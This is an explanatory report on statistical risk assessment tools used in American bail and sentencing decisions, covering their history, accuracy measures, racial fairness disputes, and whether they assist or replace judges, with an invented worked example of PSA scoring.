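# Risk assessment tools in bail and sentencing: assisting or replacing the judge

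## Bail, sentencing and the tools that predict risk

A risk assessment tool is a fixed formula or statistical model that uses facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, to predict misconduct. American courts use these tools mainly at bail hearings and at sentencing. At a bail hearing, soon after arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Sentencing follows a conviction. A judge makes the order at both stages, and people have long argued about how far a prediction should influence that order, or even determine it.

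### The bail decision

Bail hearings are short. In *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin report that the hearings they watched in four Illinois counties in June 2022 had median lengths of four to six minutes. Judges gave no reason for between 49% and 88% of their decisions, depending on the county. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, prosecutors who argued for higher bail usually cited the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record, while defence lawyers cited jobs, education and ties to the community. Judges who gave reasons most often mentioned the defendant's risk score and whether the defendant was already on parole or probation. In the months after Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, hearings at which the prosecutor sought detention typically took 10 to 30 minutes, but hearings that only set release conditions stayed brief.

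Accounts differ on how much the judge knows by then. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts that use the Public Safety Assessment. Its *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists the arresting officer's report, the criminal history, the strength of the evidence, family, work and housing, and perhaps argument from both lawyers. In The Bail Project's *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data*, Pierre Bergeron, a former Ohio appellate judge who spent years reviewing bail decisions, says, "Most of the time, no evidence is introduced at all." Both organisations have a stake, since APPR promotes its tool and The Bail Project raises money to pay people's bail. But a median of about five minutes makes Bergeron's account easier to believe for routine cases.

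Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute, a think tank, lists the orders a judge can choose from. The judge can release defendants on recognizance, which relies on their promise to return to court, or on an unsecured bond, which adds a debt they owe only if they fail to return. The judge can also set conditions that do not involve money, such as supervision, or demand money bail, which defendants must post before they are released. Where the law permits, the judge can order detention outright. Money bail often keeps defendants in jail too. In Philadelphia between 2008 and 2013, 40% of defendants with bail of $500 stayed in jail, according to *Pretrial Detention and Bail* (2022). In Houston over the same years, more than half of people charged with misdemeanours (the less serious class of offence) waited for trial in jail, and their average bail was $2,786.

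To choose among these orders, a judge has to predict whether the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new offence before the case ends, both of which count as pretrial misconduct. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, nearly half the states require courts to impose the least restrictive conditions that will secure appearance, public safety or both. The Vera Institute of Justice's *A Means to an End* explains that New York has long been an exception, because the sole purpose of bail there is to bring the person back to court. In every state, the defendant is still presumed innocent and the judge is not supposed to be punishing anyone, so the decision rests almost entirely on a forecast, which makes it an obvious place to try a statistical tool.

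### Sentencing

A forecast of risk can never be enough to decide a sentence. On the retributive view, the court should consider only the crime committed and how much the offender is to blame for it. On the utilitarian view, punishment is justified by preventing crime, whether by restraining this offender or by deterring others. Most American practice mixes the two, and *Assessing Risk* (2019) traces the most influential mixture to the legal scholar Norval Morris, who named it "limiting retributivism". In this theory, what the offender deserves sets the maximum sentence, and the judge may consider the risk of another crime within that limit. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute drafts for the states, takes a similar approach. It directs state sentencing commissions to develop tools that identify offenders with an unusually low risk,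 whom judges may then spare prison or give a shorter term.

Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not determine the sentence. A 60-year-old first offender who has emptied a pension fund may pose almost no further danger, but many people would still want them sent to prison.

### What the tools are

*Assessing Risk* defines a risk factor as anything that precedes an outcome and correlates with it. The factor need not cause the outcome. Younger people, for example, are rearrested at higher rates, and a tool can use age to predict rearrest without any theory of why the two are correlated.

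Most courts use simpler tools than the terms "algorithm" and "AI" suggest. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer searches large data sets for complex patterns. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify was a system at the Pennsylvania parole board. The typical tool is a short weighted checklist. In New York City, the Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) starts each defendant at 25 points and subtracts points for each of eight factors that applies. Of the people who kept all 25 points, 97.7% came to every required hearing, compared with 36.1% of those left with three points or fewer.

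Three tools come up again and again in the research:

- The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and offers free, uses nine factors and a public points system to predict failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest.
- COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of the company Equivant, formerly Northpointe, which discloses little about its formula, though outside attempts to reconstruct it point to a simple weighted sum.
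- The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), a product of clinical psychology and criminology from the 1990s, is among the most widely used tools in the world for sentencing and probation.

The formula produces a numerical risk score. Officials then usually sort the scores into risk levels such as low, moderate and high. Each level is only a range of scores, though it sounds like a verdict on a person. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) gives the example of a "high risk" label that stands for a 45% chance of arrest within a year, so most people with that label would not be arrested within that year.

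A recommendation turns a prediction into a proposed action, such as release without money bail. The PSA's formula does not produce recommendations, as APPR stresses, and local officials have to write the table that links scores to conditions of release. The judge is free to depart from the recommendation, and a decision that does so is called an override.

### From parole boards to bail reform

Prediction by checklist is nearly a century old. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 men released on parole. Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable. The facts included marital status, work history, criminal record and conduct in prison, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*. Illinois used the method for decades. Stevenson and Cox place it within eugenic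 criminology, the belief that crime comes mostly from an inborn defect in certain classes of people, and they find the concepts and language of that belief in Burgess's tool. They do not think this origin condemns today's tools, but they worry that the label "high risk" can lead people to see the danger in a person's nature rather than their circumstances, as eugenic criminology did.

Scoring came to bail later, in October 1961, when the Vera Institute of Justice began the Manhattan Bail Project, according to the institute's *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process*. The project scored defendants on their ties to the community to show judges whom they could release without money. Parole boards elsewhere were slow to adopt Burgess's idea. Four states used statistical models for parole in the 1980s and 26 did by the 2000s, according to the Prindle Institute's *An Algorithm Locked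 Me Up*. Newer tools such as the LSI-R also included factors that can change, such as attitudes and needs, so that probation staff could use the results to plan treatment as well as to predict risk.

The use of risk assessment tools in bail decisions expanded greatly in the 2010s. Reformers objected that money bail jailed people for being poor, and a risk score seemed to offer judges another basis for release. Kentucky adopted the PSA statewide in 2013. Between 2012 and 2018, 29 states enacted 58 laws on pretrial risk assessment (Widgery, 2018, *Pretrial Release*).

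### How widely courts use them

Pretrial risk assessment is now common but far from universal. In *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people in 2019, and 48% reported having it in place. This figure is rough because the researchers counted a practice as present if any one official in the county reported it, and for about 17% of counties the answer was "don't know". Among counties with more than half a million people, 72% had a tool or were working on one, compared with 49% of those with fewer than 100,000.

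The PSA has spread since then. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities, three of which joined in 2026. COMPAS is famous, but an older inventory, *National Tools*, found it used at bail in only 11 counties. Petis counts 24 states, including Hawaii, whose bail statutes provide for risk assessment.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 US states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. In the UK, the reports that probation officers write for judges before sentencing include reoffending scores (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022, *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*).

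### How well a tool predicts

Researchers judge the tools by a few standard measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a tool sorts 300 defendants into two risk levels, judges release them all, and researchers later check what happened.

| | High risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial misconduct | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No misconduct | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

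The false positive rate is the share of people with no misconduct whom the tool had rated high risk. Here that is 60 out of 240, or 25%. It is easy to confuse with the share of high-risk people who had no misconduct, which is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

Calibration measures how closely a tool's predicted rates of misconduct match the actual rates. If a tool gives 100 high-risk defendants a 40% chance of misconduct and 200 low-risk defendants a 10% chance, it is perfectly calibrated when 40 of the first group and 20 of the second commit misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few published evaluations report calibration.

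The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. Stevenson and Doleac define it as the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. In the example, the tool correctly ranks 50% of all possible pairs of one defendant with misconduct and one without. It ranks 8% the wrong way round and gives both people the same level in the other 42%. Ties count half, so the AUC is about 0.71.

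That is a realistic value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that one systematic review found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and that another found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in the larger studies. The tools do predict risk, but with a lot of error. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, doesn't show this. The tool in the example is right about 220 people out of 300, while a rule that called everyone low risk would be right about 240 without distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

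The evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts risk much better than checklists do, perhaps because a criminal record offers only a few facts to work with. Stevenson and Doleac trained a machine-learning model on Virginia's sentencing data, using many more inputs than the state's checklist. The model's AUC was 0.591, compared with 0.579 for the checklist. Both numbers are low, partly because Virginia scores only people convicted of similar nonviolent offences, who are hard to tell apart.

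These measures can also conflict. Take a second group of 300 defendants, in which the tool places 200 at high risk and 100 at low, and suppose the same 40% and 10% go on to misconduct. Calibration is as good as before. But 210 people in this group have no misconduct, and 120 of them were labelled high risk, so the false positive rate is 57%, compared with 25% in the first group. Much of the dispute over COMPAS and race is about this conflict between measures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Other researchers answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race, as the Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* recounts. Both findings can be true. When two groups have different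 recorded rates of misconduct, no tool with a realistic error rate can equalise all these measures at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Setting the cut-off between low and high risk requires a similar choice, because a lower cut-off catches more people who will go on to misconduct but also mislabels more who will not.

### Arrests are not crimes

All of these figures treat the recorded outcome as the true one, but a rearrest only records something the police did. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrests involve no crime. The police also find more crime where they look harder. The Brookings Institution notes that Black and white Americans have used marijuana at roughly equal rates, but courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often, so a tool trained on those convictions would rate Black defendants as riskier when their conduct was the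 same. Testing the tool against similar records would not expose the error. British officials acknowledge the limitation by referring to "proven" reoffending, which, as Zilka and colleagues note, covers only offences known to the authorities. Convictions for violent crime seem to track real offending more closely. Failure to appear is also a better measure, since it depends much less on where the police patrol.

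How much these errors affect a defendant depends on how the judge uses the score. In augmentative use, the judge weighs the score with everything else in the case before deciding. In substitutive use, the score determines the decision, either because a rule makes it binding or because the judge defers to it in practice.

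## What it means for a tool to assist or to replace a judge

Suppose two judges see the same "high risk" score for the same defendant. One also hears that he missed his last court date because he was in hospital, and releases him. The other sets money bail without asking anything more. The first judge's use of the score is augmentative, and the second's is substitutive.

In augmentative use, the decision depends on both the tool's output and everything else the judge knows about the case. In substitutive use, it depends on the tool's output alone. Neither term covers a judge who ignores the output and relies only on the other information.

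These definitions depend on how a judge uses a tool. One judge may treat a PSA printout as one piece of information, while another, or the same judge at the end of a long day, may simply follow it.

### Where the words come from

"Augmentative" and "substitutive" are descriptive labels rather than terms of art, but the contrast is familiar in writing about courts. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, argued that sentencing tools hold promise if they help judges exercise discretion "rather than usurp them". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) cites Donohue for the idea that AI "could augment judges' abilities instead of substituting them". The paper proposes letting judges see a prediction, based on past sentencing decisions, before they settle on a sentence. It also warns that automation bias might lead judges to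 rely on the prediction without analysing it further, in which case a tool meant to augment their judgment would replace it.

These words have different meanings elsewhere. In *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?*, a study of how generative AI may affect jobs in the US federal government, Resh, Ming and colleagues (2025) use "complementarity" for AI that enhances a worker's existing skills without altering the role, and "augmentation" for AI that requires workers to change how they exercise those skills. Under these definitions, a risk score that a judge treats as one more fact in the file would probably count as complementarity. Alfieri (2024) notes that augmenting and replacing people are intuitive ideas that lack comprehensive definitions across fields.

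### Where published schemes draw the line

The most useful scheme for bail comes from Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of Kentucky. It sets out four settings, in order of how much they rely on an algorithm:

1. The judge gets no information from an algorithm.
2. The judge gets a prediction but no recommendation.
3. The judge gets a prediction and a recommendation.
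4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Under this scheme, a person makes the final decision in every setting except the last, so replacement begins there. Albright is more interested in the step from a prediction to a recommendation, which researchers often overlook because they call both "the algorithm". The same prediction can support many different recommendations, so a recommendation also reflects somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable.

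The four settings also help distinguish two kinds of study. Studies that find algorithms outperforming judges usually compare judges who have no tool with decisions made by the algorithm alone. Studies of courts that have adopted a tool compare judges who don't have it with judges who have it and keep their discretion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same distinction between "AI-versus-Human" and "AI-plus-Human" research, and point out that answering one question does not answer the other. A tool could predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, for example if they routinely disregard it.

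Other schemes also classify tools by who acts last. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), written at RAND for the Council on Criminal Justice, distinguishes three levels of automation. In a fully automated system, no person is involved. Where human review is required, a person must approve the action before it happens. Decision support only supplies material to a person who keeps full responsibility. The taxonomy puts pretrial risk tools and sentencing recommendations in the "human review required" group. That group suits a recommendation, which a judge can approve or reject, better than a score with no recommendation attached. *AI Jurisprudence*, a law article, sorts judges into AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated. A typology of AI in politics lists five things AI may do to the decision maker: support, assist, alleviate, augment or supplant, of which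 only "supplant" plainly means that the person no longer decides.

Some arrangements do not fit on a single scale from assisting to replacing. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* describes two kinds of hybrid court. In one, AI helps a judge much as a law clerk would. In the other, AI decides low-level cases first and a human reviewer hears the appeals. Whether this second design replaces the judge depends on who appeals. If five losing parties in 100 appeal, a person considers those five cases and the system alone decides the other 95.

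Donohue distinguishes assisting from replacing a judge by the effect on the judge's discretion, and describes three roles a machine could play: manipulator, master and mentor. The example of a master is the federal sentencing guidelines before 2005, when judges had to follow them. The guidelines set a range and allowed departures in unusual cases, so Donohue overstates their effect in writing that they removed discretion entirely. The manipulator is a risk score that leaves the judge legally free to decide but "anchors" the decision by pulling the judge's thinking towards the score. A precise-looking number about future crime may lead a judge to think mainly about keeping the offender locked up and to neglect the other purposes of punishment. A mentor would show judges what their colleagues did in comparable cases, and why.

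Albright's scale sorts tools by what the judge receives, so a manipulative score and a helpful one can have the same setting. Donohue's roles distinguish the two, but they are harder to apply because nobody can tell from a court's rules whether a score anchors the judge.

Some definitions do not distinguish between assisting a decision-maker and replacing one. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that Albright quotes, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". That may be sensible for a law meant to cover every system, but it does not help determine whether a judge is still making the decision.

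### Three separate questions

Describing a tool as assisting or replacing a judge conflates three questions: who has the legal authority to decide, what the tool supplies, and how much the decision depends on the tool in practice.

Legal authority is the easiest of the three to establish. In American courts it nearly always stays with the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that AI does not replace human judgment in practice, on the grounds that a human makes the final decision. That addresses legal authority but not the other two questions. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) reports that some jurisdictions make the use of risk assessment tools mandatory, and that judges' freedom to override them varies. A mandatory tool takes authority away from judges only if they must follow its output, rather than just consider it. In Utah, for example, a sentencing judge must consider a recommendation from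 the state's probation and parole office that takes account of risk and of needs such as education, substance abuse and homelessness, but the judge still makes the final decision (*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, 2020).

When a judge must obey a tool, the legislators or officials who wrote that rule replace the judge, because they choose the risk cut-off for detention and the software applies it. A prediction ranks defendants by risk but does not determine how many to detain. Albright compares bail with the systems that some American counties use to allocate housing to homeless people. The number of homes is fixed, so a ranking largely determines who gets one. Bail has no fixed supply, so someone must choose the cut-off.

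A tool can give the judge information, advice or a default. A statement that 20% of people with this score missed court is information. A recommendation to release someone without money bail is advice. It becomes a default if it stands unless the judge gives a reason to depart from it.

In June 2011, Kentucky changed the role of its risk assessment from informing the judge's decision to setting a default. Before then, a pretrial officer called the judge to describe the case and could mention the risk level. Under the new law, the officer had to report the level, and the recommendation for defendants at low or moderate risk was release without money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but according to Albright, a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

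That is a weak default, at least formally. If a state required written findings for every override, judges would have the same formal authority, but using it would take much more work. Paperwork may not be the main deterrent, though. Albright argues that a recommendation also changes who gets the blame. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation. A judge who is more lenient than the recommendation can't share the blame this way. So saying two words can take almost no effort and still feel risky, and the strength of a default depends partly on local politics.

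The hardest question is how far the decision depends on the tool in practice, because the statutes and forms do not show this. Warren and colleagues observe that individual risk tools are "nominally advisory" but often shape outcomes. Short hearings don't prove that judges defer to the score. A judge with five minutes and little evidence could rely on it as the clearest information in the file, but could also skip it and go by the charge.

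A tool's effect on decisions can be the opposite of what its legal status suggests. Imagine a county where the law calls the score advisory, but a judge with 60 cases to get through in a morning signs whatever order the form recommends. No fact about a defendant ever leads the judge to depart from it, so the tool has replaced the judge in practice. In a neighbouring county, the statute requires the judge to consider the score and explain any override. The judge there says "flight risk" whenever she wants money bail, as she did before the tool arrived, so the score has no effect on her decisions. Someone who compared only the statutes would wrongly conclude that the tool had more influence in the second county.

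### The main arrangements

The table sorts the usual arrangements by legal authority and by what the tool supplies.

| Arrangement | What the judge receives | Who has legal authority | What an override takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The case file and argument | The judge | Does not arise | A county without a risk assessment tool |
| Information | A risk score or level | The judge | Does not arise, as there is no recommendation | Kentucky before June 2011 |
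| Advice | A score and a recommendation | The judge | Deciding otherwise | Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin |
| Advice with a duty to consider it | A recommendation based partly on risk | The judge | Considering the advice, then deciding otherwise | Sentencing in Utah |
| Default | A recommendation that stands unless the judge gives a reason | The judge | Giving a reason, however short | Kentucky after June 2011, for low and moderate risk |
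| Tool first, judge on appeal | Only the cases that someone appeals | A judge, but only on appeal | An appeal by one of the parties | A design that legal scholars discuss |
| Binding rule | Nothing to decide | Whoever wrote the rule | Not possible | Simulations that set a formula against judges |

The binding rule replaces the judge by definition. In the four rows from information to default, the tool could assist the judge or replace the judge, or the judge could ignore it. Judges are more likely to defer to a default than to information alone, but only evidence about actual decisions can show what happens in a particular court.

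### Why agreement does not measure replacement

The agreement rate is very weak evidence of whether a tool has replaced the judge. It is the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation, and courts can calculate it from their own records.

Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, and in each one a tool recommends either release or money bail. Without seeing the recommendations, the judge would have matched them in 65 cases. After seeing them, the judge matches them in 70. The agreement rate is 70%, but the tool's net influence is only the increase of five percentage points.

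It is unsurprising for a judge who has not seen the recommendations to match 65 of them, because the judge and the tool both draw on the criminal record and many cases are easy. Some agreement would also arise by chance. Suppose the tool recommends release in 80% of cases and a judge releases 80% of defendants at random. Both will favour release in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and money bail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree in 68% of cases.

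The net figure is better than the agreement rate, but it doesn't show how many decisions the judge changed. Out of 100 decisions, a net figure of five points could mean that the judge changed five, all towards the recommendation, or that the judge changed 25, with 15 moving towards it and 10 moving away.

A tool can lead a judge to depart from its recommendation. A judge who was about to release someone may see "moderate risk" on the form, find that worse than expected and set money bail, even though the recommendation at that level is release. The tool has then both changed the decision and lowered the agreement rate.

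The five points are the difference between the number of decisions that move towards the recommendation, *t*, and the number that move away, *a*, so *t* − *a* = 5. Without the tool, the judge would have departed from the recommendation in only 35 cases, so *t* is at most 35 and *a* is at most 30. The total number of changed decisions, *t* + *a*, can therefore be anything from 5 to 65.

Similarly, the release rate can stay the same even when a tool changes a judge's decisions. If a tool leads a judge to release 12 people who would have faced money bail, and to set money bail for 12 others who would have been released, 24 people receive different orders but the release rate does not change.

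To measure a tool's influence, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this as a comparison between the decision a human makes alone and the decision the same human makes with the machine's advice. Nobody can observe both in one case, because a judge who has seen a score can't then decide as if they hadn't. A randomised trial instead compares similar groups of cases decided with and without the tool, as in the Dane County experiment that *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses. There, a fixed formula combines the PSA's three scores with other information to recommend either money bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Such a trial can estimate the 65 and the 70 in the invented example. Without further assumptions, it cannot identify which individual decisions changed, so the range from 5 to 65 would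 remain.

Even a perfect measure of how much a tool influences a judge's decisions would not show whether it has replaced the judge. A judge might change 40 decisions in 100 because the score was informative, and still weigh it against the other facts every time. Another judge might accept every recommendation without scrutiny yet change only two decisions, because the recommendations happened to match the judge's old habits.

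A closer test is to compare defendants who have the same score and recommendation. The judge is contributing something if their orders differ according to relevant facts that the tool leaves out, and probably isn't if they all get the same order whatever the facts. Variation alone doesn't prove careful judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that only the judge can see, such as expressions of remorse, from noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Both make decisions vary among people with the same score, and court records seldom show which one caused the variation.

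### Replacing money bail is a different matter

People who write about bail reform often speak of replacing money bail with risk assessment. They mean replacing the deposit, and the judge can keep the same role.

Money bail can be replaced without replacing the judge's decision, and the reverse is also possible. Kentucky's 2011 law added a recommendation against money bail for most defendants but left judges free to set it. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, and judges there still decide whom to detain. A bail schedule keeps money bail but replaces the judge's decision, at least for people who can pay, without any risk assessment tool. It lists a dollar amount for each charge, so an arrested person can pay at the jail and leave before seeing a judge.

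If a reform both restricts money bail and introduces a risk assessment tool, and fewer people then stay in jail, the restriction on money bail might have caused the entire drop. The drop alone would not show that the tool had guided judges, still less that a tool could replace them.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The terms "augmentative" and "substitutive" arguably divide something continuous into two categories. Albright calls the four settings a spectrum. A judge may give the score a little weight or a lot, and no particular weight marks where assistance becomes replacement. The same judge might also accept the recommendation in 90 routine cases and think hard about 10 difficult ones.

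This is right about how judges behave, and it is a good reason to apply the labels to particular uses rather than to whole courts or tools. Any cutoff between assisted and replaced judges, such as following 90% of recommendations, would be arbitrary, and the agreement rate doesn't measure how much a judge depends on the tool.

Legal authority, by contrast, can change overnight. In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the federal sentencing guidelines had to be optional to be constitutional. The guidelines themselves could stay the same, and judges who liked them could keep imposing the same sentences. But the ruling gave judges who thought the result wrong a lawful way to avoid it, which they had often lacked. That is a difference in kind for a defendant with an unusual case, but it matters much less if the judge never uses the power, so formal authority can't be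 the whole definition.

Assistance and replacement are also hard to separate because a tool can take over just one part of a decision. Resh and colleagues give the example of a US border surveillance system that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to detect possible threats. Agents used to watch the feeds continuously, but now they evaluate the system's alerts. Resh and colleagues class this as substitution because the software has taken over the watching, even though a person still reviews what it detects.

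A judge could accept a tool's forecast without question and still decide how much risk justifies detention. The tool would then replace the judge's prediction but not the judge's decision. That would leave the judge little to do at a bail hearing, which mostly involves forecasting, but much more at sentencing.

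## How a case record becomes a score and a score becomes a recommendation

A recommendation based on the PSA combines a risk estimate from a national formula with a judgment from a local grid about how to respond to that risk, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart.

Owen, an invented defendant, is 26. Police arrest him for breaking a car window and stealing a laptop. He already has a pending charge for driving without a licence and a five-year-old misdemeanour conviction for theft, for which he paid a fine. Last year he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, and the court issued a warrant.

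### Scoring the record

Staff score Owen from court and police databases without speaking to him. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, adopted the PSA in June 2023 partly because it doesn't require an interview. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that the county's previous tool required a short interview, and staff could not complete enough of them to give judges a score for everyone. The drawback of skipping the interview is that nobody asks Owen why he missed court.

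APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor. Two rows in the table below combine factors, and a dash means the row does not count towards that outcome.

| Factor | Owen | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 26 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
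| Pending charge at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
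| **Total points** | | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| **Result** | | Score 4 of 6 | Score 4 of 6 | No violence flag |

Which outcomes a tool predicts is a policy choice. APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines failure to appear as a missed hearing after which the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step, so a court that rarely issues warrants will record few failures. A citation or summons counts as a new arrest, even if the police never take the person into custody.

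The factors and their points come mostly from statistical analysis. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes a data set of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, from which researchers picked the nine factors that best predicted the three outcomes. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg's *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025) puts the number of cases at about 750,000. The formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the points seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each fact changes the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Rounding makes the points easy to add up, although APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from adding them by hand, to avoid human error.

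Three of Owen's five points for new arrest come from the pending charge. Those points may be sound for predicting arrest, but regression can't be used to decide whether a court should hold an unproven accusation against him.

In another statistical step, the formula then converts the totals for failure to appear and new arrest into scores from 1 to 6. Lovins and Magnuson explain that the developers merged totals when they could find no real difference in outcomes. For example, people with three points for failure to appear missed court about as often as people with four, so both groups get a score of 4.

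The violence flag depends more on policy choices. Somebody had to decide how much risk deserves a warning, and the threshold is four points. Local officials may also decide which charges count as violent. In Multnomah County, a group that included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and victims' advocates drew up the list, which includes hazing and first-degree burglary.

### From scores to a recommendation

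Next, staff look up Owen's two scores in a local grid. Early grids were part of what the PSA's developers called a decision-making framework, which matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. According to APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Arnold Ventures replaced this in 2018 with a "release conditions matrix", which judges are supposed to consult only after deciding to release someone. The matrix should match scores to levels of support and supervision, and never recommend detention or money bail.

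Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) and the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, an older kind of decision-making framework, show how much depends on local policy. The table shows each grid's results for Owen and for two versions of him with one fact changed.

| | Montana | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | Level 2 of 3: check in at least once a month | Level 4 of 5: release with two meetings and two phone calls a month |
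| Owen without the missed hearing | Level 1: no check-ins | Level 2: release with one initial meeting and a monthly phone call |
| Owen charged with a violent offence | Usually still level 2, but the judge may set stricter conditions, including money bail | Level 5: a detention hearing |

Owen's scores are the same in both places, so every difference between the two columns comes from policy. According to Montana's matrix, its levels reflect how an advisory committee allocated the state's pretrial resources. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that the local agency's capacity determines how many defendants can receive intensive supervision. A county that hired more supervision staff might therefore move Owen up a level even though his risk had not changed.

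The missed hearing raises both of Owen's scores from 3 to 4, which adds two levels in New Orleans. The PSA has no factor for why he missed it. APPR's *Promoting Success* explains that the levels are only guidelines, so a judge who hears about the hospital can correct for this.

The three places also treat the violence flag differently. In New Orleans it automatically adds a level. In Montana it is one of the circumstances that may justify departing from the matrix. Multnomah County calculates the flag but does not show it to judges, because officials feared it would mislead them.

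Local practice does not always follow the national advice. APPR tells courts not to raise the level automatically for particular charges, arguing that this undermines the research behind the tool and that decisions should be individual. Montana still does so for charges of repeat drunk driving and of assaulting a partner or family member. APPR also advises against colouring the high-score cells red or orange, in case the colours alarm judges. APPR's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021) gave the same advice to Dane County, Wisconsin, whose framework sometimes recommended money bail.

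Dane County's framework also shows why statistics alone can't establish that a recommendation is correct. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, used early data from the county's randomised trial to work out which recommendations would best balance preventing misconduct against avoiding needless harshness. They found that the existing recommendations might be too severe unless the county put very great weight on preventing new crimes and missed hearings, and the right weight can't be determined from the data.

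### How well the scores predict

Owen's score of 4 for new arrest ranks him against other defendants, but his chance of arrest depends on where he lives. In Montana, 38% of people with that score were arrested again before their cases ended. The figure was 28% in the New Mexico courts that Severson and colleagues studied, and 26% in Multnomah County. The comparison is rough, because the New Mexico figures cover only felonies and the Multnomah County figures include only arrests that lead to a jail booking. Still, a judge in Multnomah County who relied on the Montana figure would probably overestimate a defendant's chance of arrest.

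Some judges have to rely on figures from other jurisdictions. Until local data become available, the matrix in Tuolumne County, California, shows success rates from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA (Tuolumne County, 2024). Nobody can tell yet whether those rates are accurate for Tuolumne.

This is a problem of calibration, and there is very little evidence on it. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies with almost 600,000 participants, and only two reported calibration. Both tested Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual offences. It predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 people who actually reoffended in one study and 130 in the other, though the second study's sample was small enough that chance could explain the overprediction.

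There is much more research on how well the tools rank people. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and called the results, the AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 mentioned earlier, "good to excellent". Fazel and colleagues rated the performance of sentencing tools as poor to moderate, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies. The two ranges overlap heavily, so the adjectives reflect the reviewers' standards more than the tools' performance. Fazel and colleagues avoided the usual benchmarks for AUC because researchers disagree on where to set them.

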